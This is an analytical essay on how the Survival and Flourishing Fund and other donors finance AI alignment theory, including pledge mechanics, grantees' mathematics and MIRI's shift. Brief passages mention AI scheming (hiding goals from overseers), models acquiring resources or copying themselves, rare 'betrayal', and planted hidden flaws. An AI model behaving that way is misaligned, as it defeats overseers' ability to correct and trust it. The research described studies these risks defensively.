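In 2024 the committee made 28 grants. The largest was $4 million to Mila, the Montreal AI institute, and others went to the Signal Foundation, Lightcone and several policy groups. The committee also made an unconditional gift of $200,000 to Mowshowitz, who was a Recommender that year. The Topos Institute was the only theory group among the recipients, and it received $400,000, or 2.4% of the committee's money. The committee gave nothing to agent foundations in the narrow sense, even though Critch has worked in the field.

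### How matching pledges work

The applicant decides whether to ask for a matching pledge and sets its terms in the application. The matching rate, from 0.25 to 4, is the number of dollars the Funder pays for each outside dollar raised. The deadline is the end of one of the four quarters after the announcement. In SFF's example, an organisation has a $100,000 pledge with a matching rate of 2 and a deadline of 31 December 2025. It must raise $50,000 in donations by then to receive the full pledge. If it raises $20,000, it gets $40,000.

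Applicants can also name a baseline, the amount they want as an ordinary grant before any pledge begins. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, if the organisation in the example set its baseline at $35,000, a recommendation of $20,000 would be an ordinary grant. A recommendation of $100,000 would consist of a $35,000 ordinary grant and a $65,000 pledge, and one of $250,000 would consist of a $150,000 ordinary grant and the full $100,000 pledge. A group with a high baseline may therefore receive no pledge even if it asked for one.

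Asking for a pledge raises an applicant's chances because the software also counts the value of the outside money. It first runs the round without matching. For each applicant, it then divides the combined value of the grant and the donations it should attract by the value of the grant alone. It multiplies every Recommender's curve for that applicant by this ratio and runs the round again.

If a group's curve starts at 10 and falls in a straight line to zero at $400,000, and the first run gives it $100,000, the area under that part of the curve is 875, measured in thousands of dollars. If the money is a pledge at a rate of 1 and the group claims all of it, the group ends up with $200,000 and the area is 1,500. The ratio is about 1.7, so its curve now starts at about 17 instead of 10. A lone theorist who could use only $120,000 gets almost no boost, because the area is 583 for the first $100,000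 and the rest adds only 17, for a ratio of 1.03.

That may be why hardly any lone researchers had pledges in 2025. Eisenstat, Wentworth, Lorell, CORAL, AFFINE, Payor and the Metaphysics Institute had none. The mixed groups, which employ more people and can use more money, relied heavily on pledges.

| Group | Pledge ($ thousand) | Share of recommendation | Rate | Outside donations needed ($ thousand) | Deadline |
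|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS | 994 | 98% | 1 | 994 | June 2026 |
| ACS | 306 | 43% | 1.5 | 204 | December 2025 |
| Timaeus | 206 | 75% | 0.75 | 275 | September 2026 |
| Live Theory | 70 | 55% | 1 | 70 | December 2025 |
| ALTER | 22 | 27% | 1 | 22 | March 2026 |
| Topos Institute | 20 | 9% | 1 | 20 | September 2026 |
| MIRI | 1,392 | 87% | 1 | 1,392 | December 2025 |

The pledges are not legally binding, and SFF pays them after each quarter, once it has checked the donations. It pays nothing for a quarter in which the organisation has earned less than $10,000 in matching money. Donations from Tallinn or from organisations he funds do not count. Read strictly, that could exclude grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the few other places where theorists apply, because SFF has directed Tallinn's money there.

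A matching pledge provides less money when other donors give less. If nobody else had given to PIBBSS, Tallinn's support for it would have been $20,000 instead of $1.014 million. SFF presents this as an advantage, since it wants grantees to depend less on its Funders and lets other donors help decide how much a group should get. But when research is hard for outside donors to judge, the people least able to evaluate it can block most of the money by not giving.

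### Which pledges the recipients met

MIRI raised enough to receive SFF's full matching pledge. In its first fundraiser in six years, it sought $6 million, with SFF matching the first $1.6 million (*MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, 2025). This was more than SFF had originally announced because the pledge now also covered MIRI's $215,000 Speculation Grant, so SFF's cumulative list marks the whole $1.607 million as conditional.

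According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million. Of this, $515,000 arrived before 25 December and $582,000 on the last day. The deadline may have prompted the late donations, but American charities often receive many donations at the end of the tax year, so it is hard to say how much the pledge added. More than half of the donors were new, but they gave only 38% of the money.

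Moskovitz then gave MIRI $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Together these gifts were eight times SFF's pledge, so MIRI did not depend on SFF to survive. The money did little for alignment theory, since MIRI now mainly campaigns about the danger of advanced AI.

SFF's list gives the size of the other pledges but not how much the recipients claimed. All the deadlines had passed by October 2026. To collect their full pledges, PIBBSS, ACS, Timaeus, Live Theory, ALTER and Topos together needed about $1.6 million from other donors, nearly two-thirds of it for PIBBSS.

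Matching continued in 2026 on a smaller scale. The sums that SFF marks as pledges make up about 31% of the mixed groups' money, down from about three-quarters the year before. Pledges still account for $482,000 of PIBBSS's $564,000 and $159,000 of Iliad's $179,000. Topos is the only core group with a pledge. Tallinn recommended $6,000 outright and $418,000 in matching money for it, while Moskovitz's $219,000 is unconditional. SFF doesn't count donations from any Funder of the round towards a match, so Topos presumably can't use Moskovitz's grant and has to raise the money elsewhere.

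## What the funded researchers work on and how far they rely on the Fund

In 2025 SFF recommended $202,000 for James Payor's research and $220,000 for the Topos Institute. Payor works alone, so the money could pay for about a year of his time. Topos employs researchers in Berkeley and Oxford and has had contracts with government research agencies, so it could probably survive without SFF. Most core theory groups have one or two people and are closer to Payor's position. How much they need a patient donor also depends on what they produce, because researchers whose methods already work on real software can seek funding from more sources than those who can offer only theorems.

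### Payor's lemma

Payor's best-known result is a lemma in logic with a six-line proof. It bears on how programs that can read each other's source code could trust each other.

When two programs play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would betray a program that behaved identically but had one variable with a different name. Researchers connected with MIRI proposed a better design called FairBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate and cooperates if it finds one. A proof using Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's.

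Payor's lemma gives a simpler route to cooperation. Here x means "everyone in the group cooperates" and □x means "the group can prove x". In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) interprets □x → x as a claim that the group is trustworthy, meaning that if it proves that it will cooperate, it does. Suppose the group can prove that it will cooperate if it can prove itself trustworthy. Then, by the lemma, it can prove that it will cooperate. In symbols, if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x, where ⊢ means that a proof exists.

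The proof needs two rules. If the group has proved a statement, it can also prove that it can prove that statement. If it can prove both "A implies B" and A, it can prove B.

| Step | Statement | Reason | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | A true statement follows from anything | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Both rules, applied to step 1 | If it can prove it will cooperate, it can prove it is trustworthy |
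| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | The assumption | If it can prove it is trustworthy, it cooperates |
| 4 | □x → x | Steps 2 and 3 | The group is trustworthy |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | First rule, applied to step 4 | It can prove it is trustworthy |
| 6 | x | Steps 3 and 5 | The group cooperates |

Step 4 is the kind of self-trust that Löb's theorem makes hard to obtain. It causes no contradiction here because the theorem allows a system to prove "if x is provable, then x is true" when x has a proof, and step 6 provides one.

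*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023) applies the lemma to three programs, each of which cooperates if it can prove the group is trustworthy. Together, their rules satisfy the lemma's assumption, so all three cooperate. By Critch's count, the proof takes about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that first establishes Löb's theorem. The programs also don't have to work out what the second predicts the third will predict about the first.

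They are also not easy to exploit, provided they all use the same logic and cooperate only when they can prove the group trustworthy. If one of them always defects, "everyone cooperates" is false. The other two could then prove the group trustworthy only by proving that this false statement has no proof, which would mean proving their own logic consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out, so they defect too.

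The result depends on the strong idealisations that each program sees the others' complete code, can search through proofs of any length, and is certain of whatever it proves. Abram Demski, a former MIRI researcher, discussed the assumption of certainty in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025). He considers cooperation based on Löb's theorem very fragile, because a small difference in the strength of two programs' logics can determine whether they cooperate, even if each is confident that both logics are sound. He thinks Payor's lemma has a better chance of working with probabilities, but he had not yet found a general decision procedure based on it. An earlier attempt, *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023), now carries a note in which its author calls the framing "somewhat confused" but stands by some of the intuitions.

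A probabilistic version matters because the lemma adds little when everything is certain. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026), by a pseudonymous LessWrong author, proposed a "Payorian FairBot", which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent would cooperate given a proof of its own cooperation. Showing that two of these programs cooperate required considering possible worlds two levels deep, compared with four for the original FairBot. In July 2026 the author reported in another post that the new program was equivalent to the original. The new program cooperates only when it has found a proof, so whenever it cooperates, it can also prove that it does. Combining the two proofs gives a proof that the opponent cooperates, which is what FairBot looks for.

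Payor had the lemma by February 2023, several months before Lightspeed Grants first paid him, so it shows the kind of research he does but did not result from Tallinn's money. Any practical use is probably many years away. AI systems can now prove hard theorems, but they make decisions using billions of learned numbers that nobody can yet prove much about.

### When two minds must share a concept

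John Wentworth and David Lorell study when it is safe to assume that something in an AI's model of the world corresponds to a human concept. A person who asks an AI to protect a forest, for example, assumes this about "forest". Wentworth described his wider plan in a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. He hopes to understand agents by first working out which summaries of the world any good predictor would use. The interview also covers how to recognise agency in bacteria and financial markets.

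Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who make the same predictions about their observations but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Call the agents Alice and Bob. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob happens to use, as long as it accounts for the connections between the observations. She gets one if her latent is natural, which means that it meets two conditions:

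- **Mediation.** Given the latent Λ, the observations carry no further information about each other. For two observations, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Each observation is enough on its own to work out the latent.

If somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times, they can estimate the bias closely from either the first thousand flips or the second. Once they know the bias, the first thousand flips don't help them predict the second thousand. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent.

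The main theorem takes a few lines to prove in the exact case. Once Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything calculated from X₁ is independent of anything calculated from X₂. Alice can calculate her latent from either one, so it must be independent of itself, which is possible only if it cannot vary. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee, a converse stated in the forum version of *Natural Latents*. Their theorems hold approximately when the conditions are only approximately met.

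Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. If two coins land the same way three times in four, seeing one doesn't make the other certain, so the only quantities that can be determined exactly from either coin alone are constants. A constant doesn't explain why the coins tend to match, so mediation fails. How many human concepts resemble the bias of a coin, and how many resemble this pair of coins, is an empirical question.

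A bigger worry is the assumption that the two agents make the same predictions. An AI much more capable than its makers would predict better than they do, and might use different concepts. Proving that a concept must be present in a network also leaves much work to do before anyone can find it there and build a goal around it.

Still, the work has had some careful readers, which Mowshowitz feared much decision theory lacks. One of them wrote a shorter proof of the main theorem as an exercise and posted it as *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* suggests a quantity that a computer could probably optimise more easily than the two conditions. A method like that could make tests on real data possible within a few years, but using the theory to direct an AI would take much longer.

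Sam Eisenstat studies much the same question with a theory he calls condensation, which Demski explained on LessWrong in November 2025. The theory can be pictured as someone keeping notes on many variables so that a reader with a question about one of them can look up only the relevant notes. A fact that matters to several variables goes into one shared note. Good notes let a reader reconstruct any group of variables by reading little more than the information the group contains. Eisenstat's main result is that two people who both keep nearly optimal notes will have approximately matching notes. He proposes that concepts are the notes shared by several variables.

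With two variables and perfect notes, condensation's condition is equivalent to Wentworth and Lorell's. A reader recovers X₁ from the shared note and a private one, and X₂ from the shared note and another private one. If no information is wasted, each variable determines the shared note, and the shared note accounts for the whole connection between the variables, so it is a natural latent. Condensation is more ambitious because it covers many variables with overlapping connections. Like the work on natural latents, it is far from practical use, and a gap remains between its theorem about ideal note-keepers and a trained network.

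Dovetail, led by Alex Altair, studies the related question of whether anything that reliably behaves like an agent must have an agent's internal parts, such as a model of its surroundings. If so, people could look for those parts in an AI system before it did anything dangerous. Part of the group's work is training newcomers in the relevant mathematics.

### Learning in a world too large to model

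Vanessa Kosoy's group, CORAL, pursues what she calls the learning-theoretic agenda. Its long-term goal is an agent that learns what its user wants and has a mathematical bound on how badly it can perform. The standard measure of performance is regret, the difference between the reward the agent collects and the reward it would have collected with the best strategy for its environment.

Most guarantees of this kind assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. That assumption fails for an agent inside the world, because the world contains the agent itself and others as complex as it is. To address this, Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel. In this theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action that does best in the worst case within the set.

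When every second bit in a sequence is zero and another agent freely chooses the rest, an ordinary Bayesian learner needs a probability for each of the agent's choices. It may learn nothing if all its hypotheses about the agent are wrong. An infra-Bayesian learner can adopt the hypothesis "every second bit is zero" without assigning probabilities to the other bits. It then wins its bets on the zeros and doesn't bet on the rest.

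In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), Kosoy studied a learner that may answer a question with several labels. An answer counts as correct if it includes the true label and the true hypothesis rules out none of the others. She proved that, for any class of hypotheses, the number of mistakes that even the best learner must make over N questions either stays below a fixed number, grows roughly with the square root of N, or grows in proportion to N. With 10,000 questions, that could mean a handful of mistakes, around a hundred, or thousands. She and Appel also published regret bounds in 2025 for agents whose hypotheses are sets of probability distributions.

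Experts in learning theory can check these results, which gives CORAL a better claim to academic respect than most agent foundations research. But the results are a long way from CORAL's goal, and reaching it in ten years would be quick. The algorithms behind such bounds usually take far too much computation to run, and CORAL still needs a theory of how an agent could identify its user and infer the user's values.

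### Timaeus and Topos

Timaeus builds on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed to explain statistical models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Neural networks are extreme examples of such models, and Timaeus can now test its ideas on them.

The group's central measure is the local learning coefficient, λ. It describes the region of parameter settings near a trained network's own whose error is within ε of the network's. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly like ε^λ. If a model has one parameter w and its error is w², the region runs from −√ε to √ε, so λ is ½. If the error is w⁴, the minimum is flatter and λ is ¼. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with d parameters, λ is d/2. For neural networks it is usually much lower, because many changes to the parameters barely affect the error. The coefficient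 therefore measures how complex a network's solution is, which the number of parameters does not.

Watanabe showed that an ideal Bayesian learner with n examples prefers the solution with the lowest value of nL + λ log n, where L is the solution's average error. Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.11 and a λ of 10, and a complex one has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 100. The learner switches from the simple solution to the complex one after about 104,000 examples. Timaeus is interested in sudden changes like this because a model might acquire a dangerous ability in the same way.

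Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked the coefficient while training a small two-layer language model and used its changes to divide training into stages. The model first learned which words tend to follow each other, then common phrases, and later how to continue patterns from earlier in the text. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), Timaeus researchers used a related measure to draw pictures of how a small model's parts develop. The pictures showed known structures and an unexpected component that counts spaces.

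It is uncertain whether this will work on the largest models. Researchers have to estimate the coefficient by sampling, which gets harder as networks grow, and they can't determine what a model has learned from a change in the coefficient alone. But they can find out within months whether the approach works, sooner than in any other theoretical programme SFF supports.

Topos develops mathematics for assembling complicated models from simple ones. Category theory suits this because it describes things by how they connect. A biologist with one model of how rabbits breed and another of how foxes hunt them can use the theory to specify exactly how to join the two, so that the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts and their connections. Sophie Libkind and David Jaz Myers set out a general framework for joining models this way in *Towards a Double Operadic Theory of Systems* (2025). People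 can draw models in CatColab, the institute's software, and simulate them.

Scientists can use CatColab now, but its connection to alignment is more remote. Some researchers hope to check an AI's plans against a formal model of the world before anyone carries them out. This would require far larger models than anyone can write today and a reliable method for combining them. Topos's mathematics might provide that method, but the institute would have reasons to do nearly all of its work even if nobody worried about AI.

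### MIRI after agent foundations

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. Between 2017 and 2020 it moved towards a more engineering-heavy programme, and in late 2020 it began to scale back alignment research. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee speaking personally said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee considered the agent foundations team an obvious success because its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. Another commenter objected that MIRI gave donors too little evidence to judge such claims, and asked for a list of projects with their costs.

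In 2024 MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its leaders doubted that anyone would solve alignment in time, and they had become somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development for long enough to find another way.

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. According to *MIRI updates*, the leadership had considered redirecting the team, or keeping it as an independent group within MIRI's legal structure with its own restricted funding, but decided that parting made the most sense. In the comments on the announcement, a reader asked why an organisation that wants a pause would not support research to do during the pause. A MIRI employee replied that the leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep funding it, though the employee thought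 it was good that the field existed.

Another commenter, who was helping the team find a new home, had drafted an open letter against the decision but came to think the theorists would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agenda than staying in an organisation that doubted their work.

Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had secured no funding. The decision process, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. He opened an account on Patreon, where supporters pay monthly, but one reader calculated that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest tier to earn a salary.

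He continues to work on the self-trust problem, which he calls tiling. He studies when an agent that can modify itself will preserve its safe properties, and when people can justifiably trust an AI. He also said that MIRI's secrecy had burned him out and that he wanted to publish more.

Several of his former colleagues applied to SFF through AFFINE. A later commenter on *MIRI updates* said AFFINE had received only relatively small amounts. Researchers still mostly applied individually, and no institution in the field had replaced MIRI. Eisenstat ran his own programme, and Kosoy's CORAL continued separately. This partly explains why SFF's 2025 round split its core theory money among many small recipients, several of whom MIRI might once have paid.

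SFF's $1.607 million for MIRI that year is therefore weak evidence of support for theory. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* describes two main teams, one for communications and one for governance, and only "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". MIRI's median budget for 2026 was about $8 million, including $2.3 million for research, a category that covers most of its governance work. If MIRI divided SFF's money in the same proportions, about $460,000 would go to research of all kinds, and alignment theory would get only a small part of that.

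### Orthogonal, AFFINE and ARC

Orthogonal is an example of how quickly a group that relies on one donor can shrink. Tamsin Leake founded it in 2023 to write down a complete mathematical goal that would be safe for a very powerful AI to pursue. The best-known proposal, QACI, would have the AI work out what a person would have answered if someone had replaced the question on their computer with another. This avoids having to list human values, but it requires defining precisely how to locate a person and a question inside a mathematical description of the universe.

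When Leake announced the organisation in *Orthogonal*, several researchers intended to work for it full-time, and Leake was already receiving money from the Long-Term Future Fund. Orthogonal planned to share much of its work as unlisted posts. This was a reasonable precaution if the ideas were dangerous, but it made the group harder for new donors to judge. Tallinn's programmes awarded it $713,000 in 2023, and SFF has recommended nothing for it since.

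In 2026 two people from Orthogonal, Julia Persson and Noa Hölzer, were on AFFINE's core team with its creator, Mateusz Bagiński. In *AFFINE event prep*, on Manifund, they asked individual donors for two months' pay at the minimum wage. Orthogonal may still exist in some form, and Mowshowitz was still recommending it in late 2025, but it no longer looks like an organisation with several full-time researchers. The loss of SFF's support is the obvious explanation, though the researchers may also have lost confidence in the agenda.

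AFFINE had meanwhile become a training programme as well as a channel for grants. It held a month-long seminar in the Czech Republic for thirty participants, with Demski and Kosoy among the mentors. *AFFINE a retrospective* (2026) reports that the organisers told participants not to aim for results they could reach in a month, since the field still lacks the concepts to state its own problem. Participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10 on average. The rating shows that they enjoyed the seminar and felt they learned something, but the organisers admit they can't measure what they were aiming for.

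They also argue that AI makes this training more urgent. Demski told them that he could now "just keep going and keep making progress" with Claude 4.8. If AI takes over problems that people can state precisely, the scarce skill will be finding the right problems. Most short programmes select against that skill because their organisers want something to show at the end.

Paul Christiano founded ARC to do theoretical research. An evaluations team led by Beth Barnes grew alongside that work, testing whether models such as GPT-4 could acquire resources or copy themselves. This team, the larger part of ARC, separated in 2023 and became METR, while ARC continued without it. SFF gave the two organizations almost the same amount in its 2024 round, but the next year it gave METR $548,000 and ARC nothing.

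ARC's remaining team wants to predict what a neural network will do by analysing its parameters instead of running it on many inputs. Running the network can't reveal behaviour too rare for any test to trigger, such as a betrayal that happens once in a billion cases. In 2025 ARC made this goal more concrete by aiming to estimate a network's average output more accurately than random testing can with the same amount of computing. Researchers can now check progress on small networks, but a method would have to work on very large ones before it could protect anybody.

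### Who could manage without SFF

SFF's tables show that it funded Wentworth, Lorell and Payor as individuals in 2025, with recommendations averaging $230,000. Dividing other grants by that figure gives a rough estimate of how many theorists each grant could have paid for a year.

| Recipient | Whom the money has to support | Researchers the 2025 recommendation could pay | Likely reliance on SFF |
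|---|---|---|---|
| James Payor | One person | 0.9 | Very high |
| Eisenstat Research Program | Two people | 2.6 | Very high |
| Wentworth and Lorell | Two people | 2.1 | High in 2025, uncertain since |
| CORAL | Kosoy and her collaborators | 0.6 | Partial |
| Timaeus | A research staff | 1.2 | Moderate or low |
| Topos Institute | An institute with two offices | 1.0 | Low |

The estimates in the last column are inferred, because individuals working under a fiscal sponsor don't publish their own accounts, and the sponsor's tax return combines them with its other projects. Payor could have savings, consulting work or a private donor without outsiders knowing. For Eisenstat, the 2025 recommendation would have covered two people for more than a year, so there was little need for another large donor.

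Timaeus and Topos have more sources of income, but SFF's tables don't show how much those sources provide. In 2025 Mowshowitz judged that each could use more than $2 million in additional money, far more than SFF's $276,000 and $220,000. Donors also influence each other. Manifund's staff wrote in *Manifund 2025 Regrants* that public comments from two of its grantmakers, Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, had probably helped Timaeus raise more from SFF. An institution with several donors can use each one's approval to persuade the next, an advantage that a lone theorist lacks.

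MIRI is the only one of these recipients with several years of spending data available. Its 2024 tax return lists revenue of $1,534,913 (Longterm Wiki, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — Revenue*, 2026) and expenses of $6,508,701 (Longterm Wiki, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — Annual Cash Burn*, 2026).

| Period | MIRI's money | From SFF | SFF's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7 million spent | $0.88 million | 11% |
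| 2024 | $6.5 million spent | $0.05 million | under 1% |
| 2025 | About $7.1 million spent | $1.6 million | 23% |
| Winter 2025–26 | $16.3 million raised | $1.6 million (the same grant) | 10% |

In 2020, when MIRI still had its agent foundations team, SFF covered about a ninth of MIRI's spending. Other donors gave so much in 2020 and 2021 that MIRI held no fundraiser for six years, and MIRI (2024) still expected to have $16 million in reserve at the end of that year. While most agent foundations researchers worked at MIRI, SFF's grants were useful, but their jobs did not depend on them. The researchers came to need SFF's money after MIRI let them go, because they no longer had an institution's reserves to rely on.

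MIRI could also have managed without the match in 2025. It expected to end the year with $10 million, about 15 months of spending at its planned rate. MIRI says its donors have since put it in "a very strong financial position for the next few years".

ARC is a similar case on a smaller scale. Its 2024 grant would have paid for one researcher, and it has continued for two years without another SFF grant. Dovetail had also existed for some time before its first SFF grant, so it did not need SFF to survive. It may depend more on SFF from now on, because its recommended grant of $1.019 million is enough for four researchers for a year.

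Wentworth and Lorell will be a better test of how far researchers rely on SFF, which recommended $488,000 for them in 2025 and nothing in 2026. If they are still publishing at the same rate in late 2027, either they have found other donors or they had more savings than we would infer from SFF's tables. If they stop, SFF was probably their funder of last resort.

Demski's case gives mixed evidence on how far researchers rely on the Fund. SFF has never listed a grant in his name, yet he was still writing about trust between agents in November 2025 and was a mentor at AFFINE's seminar in 2026. Some of AFFINE's 2025 funding may have reached him. Either way, he lost months of research because he lost his institution, and even a generous grant a year later could not have made up for that time.

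## Where else theory groups could get money

Until 2021 the largest donors to agent foundations were Open Philanthropy and people who had made fortunes in cryptocurrency, while SFF was a minor supporter. By 2025 Open Philanthropy was spending far more on AI safety but mainly wanted to fund experiments. Theorists could also seek money from the Long-Term Future Fund, British government programmes and a few small donors. Since the summer of 2026 they have also been able to apply to Lightcone Commons, which lets many funders use SFF's method.

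### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy recommended four grants for MIRI's general support: $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million over three years in 2017, about $2.65 million over two years in 2019 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. They add up to about $14.6 million, more than twice what SFF recommended for all core theory groups from late 2022 to 2026.

Open Philanthropy had strong reservations when it made its first grant to MIRI, and it published them after asking outside experts to review several MIRI papers. It gave much more a year later, partly because a machine learning researcher it respected had written a very positive review of logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. That one reviewer seems to have influenced the decision about as much as a champion does on an SFF panel.

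The donor made no general-support grant to MIRI after the one in 2020. It may have lost interest, but MIRI also needed the money less by then. MIRI began to scale back alignment research in late 2020, and in 2021 it announced two large gifts in cryptocurrency. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, gave about $4.4 million, and an anonymous donor gave $15.6 million. MIRI could spend up to $2.5 million of the anonymous gift each year through 2024 and the remaining $5.6 million in 2025.

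Few theorists have been promised five years of income, and SFF cannot promise it through its rounds. But the donor had promised the money to MIRI, which kept the reserves when it parted with its agent foundations team in 2024.

### What Open Philanthropy asked for in 2025

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a $40 million call for technical research, is the best record of what the largest donor wanted after the rise of language models. It listed 21 research areas and marked eight that Open Philanthropy was especially eager to fund and three for which it would set a high bar. It advised applicants who could choose between areas to avoid those three.

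Seven of the eight starred areas are experimental work on existing kinds of model, such as finding inputs that make a language model misbehave, or planting a hidden flaw in a model and testing whether safety training removes it. The eighth is close to theory. It covers methods for using a model's internal structure to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to measure by sampling. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on almost exactly this problem.

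Another area, which had neither mark, was the theoretical study of inductive biases, the tendencies that make a network learn one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how a model's internal structure develops during training, a question that fits Timaeus's research well.

Agent foundations fits best under two of the areas marked with daggers: conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". Applicants for the second had to explain how their approach would avoid scheming, in which an AI hides its real goals from the people overseeing it. A theorist studying what a goal is could have applied under either heading, but would have faced a higher bar than someone testing jailbreaks.

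This is odd given Open Philanthropy's own reasons for the call. It argued that most current safety techniques would probably fail once AI systems could outsmart their overseers, and that fixing this seemed to require "fundamental research toward a more principled theory" of how AI systems behave. Agent foundations researchers have said much the same for years, but they and Open Philanthropy disagree about where to start. Open Philanthropy preferred theory about trained networks, which researchers can check against a real system. It also said that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew and was not meant to rank them by importance, so the daggers may partly reflect who was available to read the proposals.

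Timaeus had already benefited from this preference. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* lists two grants from January 2025, totaling $1.557 million, that Open Philanthropy recommended. That is more than five times SFF's 2025 recommendation for Timaeus and about 83% of the total SFF recommended for it across the six main rounds. SFF was therefore a useful second donor to Timaeus, though at times a much smaller one.

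Other industry and philanthropic money leaned further towards experiments. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, runs the AI Safety Fund, which gave over $5 million to 11 grantees, according to the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund had invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content, none of which covers mathematical work on self-trust.

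Other donors moved towards experimental research, at least in the work they asked for. But mathematical work on neural networks still had a large donor, and the claim that SFF was alone in funding theory is plausible only for agent foundations in the narrow sense.

### A billion dollars and very few people to give it away

Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed with a critic that a shortage of grantmakers had held the organization back for a year or two. He added that when his colleagues tried to find out what they were missing, they were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund.

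The shortage of grantmakers lasted as the budget grew. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) reported that Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures alone. Luke Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog and ran MIRI before he became a grantmaker, wrote that each new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Hiring one fewer usually meant that the money was granted a year later.

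A typical core theory grant from SFF in 2025 was $210,000. Someone who has to give away $30 million in a year of 2,000 working hours can spend about 14 hours on a grant of that size, and someone who has to give away $100 million can spend about four. Four hours isn't enough to understand a new theory of agency from scratch, so a large foundation can sensibly decline to look at small theoretical projects even if it thinks some of them are good.

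Coefficient Giving was also relying less on applications. It had closed a request for proposals so that staff could look for founders for projects they thought were missing, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies, better monitoring of models' reasoning, and technology for verifying international agreements. Theorists usually have their own project ideas and need a funder who will read their proposals.

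Scott Alexander, a former SFF Recommender, questioned the whole account in the comments. He pointed out that SFF hires people for a month or two, and they move millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving ought to be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop.

lukeprog replied that a group can have a funding gap even when Coefficient Giving thinks well of it. The group may want donors other than Coefficient Giving, its extra spending may be useful but fall below the foundation's bar, it may have only recently found a use for more money, or its renewal may be waiting in a queue. He didn't know many of the grantees in SFF's latest round. For some others he had information that made him doubt the grant.

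This exchange matters for theory because a missing Coefficient Giving grant could mean either that the application was rejected or that nobody had looked at the work. Another commenter, Larks, suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF which reason applied to each applicant. That would help SFF's Recommenders decide where a grant would make the most difference, and it would tell theorists whether it was worth applying again.

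Some people dispute that there are too few grantmakers. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that there are 30 to 60 worldwide. Marcus Abramovitch assumed 50 grantmakers and about 1,400 people working on AI safety, which gives 28 workers per grantmaker. He thought this was manageable, especially as many grants are renewals. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the ratio leaves out people who would join the field if they had funding. These figures also don't show how many of the 50 can follow a proof, which is the number that matters to a theorist and could easily be fewer than ten.

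Another commenter thought Coefficient Giving was short of staff because it expects them to form their own detailed opinion of each grant. Hazell replied that the field was becoming less strict about this than it had been a year before. This should help theorists, since it takes longer to form a detailed opinion of agent foundations than of a training programme.

Moskovitz's giving is the best evidence that evaluation was the obstacle. The 2025 call, which his fortune paid for, marked agent foundations with a dagger. A year later, he supplied $2.1 million of the $2.7 million for core theory groups in SFF's round, where different people read the applications. He may also have changed his mind, or picked Dovetail's $1 million himself, but even then the decision bypassed the foundation's usual process.

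### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) suited lone theorists better than a large foundation did because it funds individuals and makes small grants quickly. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, with a median response time of 29 days. It accepted 37% of all applications and half of those it did not reject at first glance.

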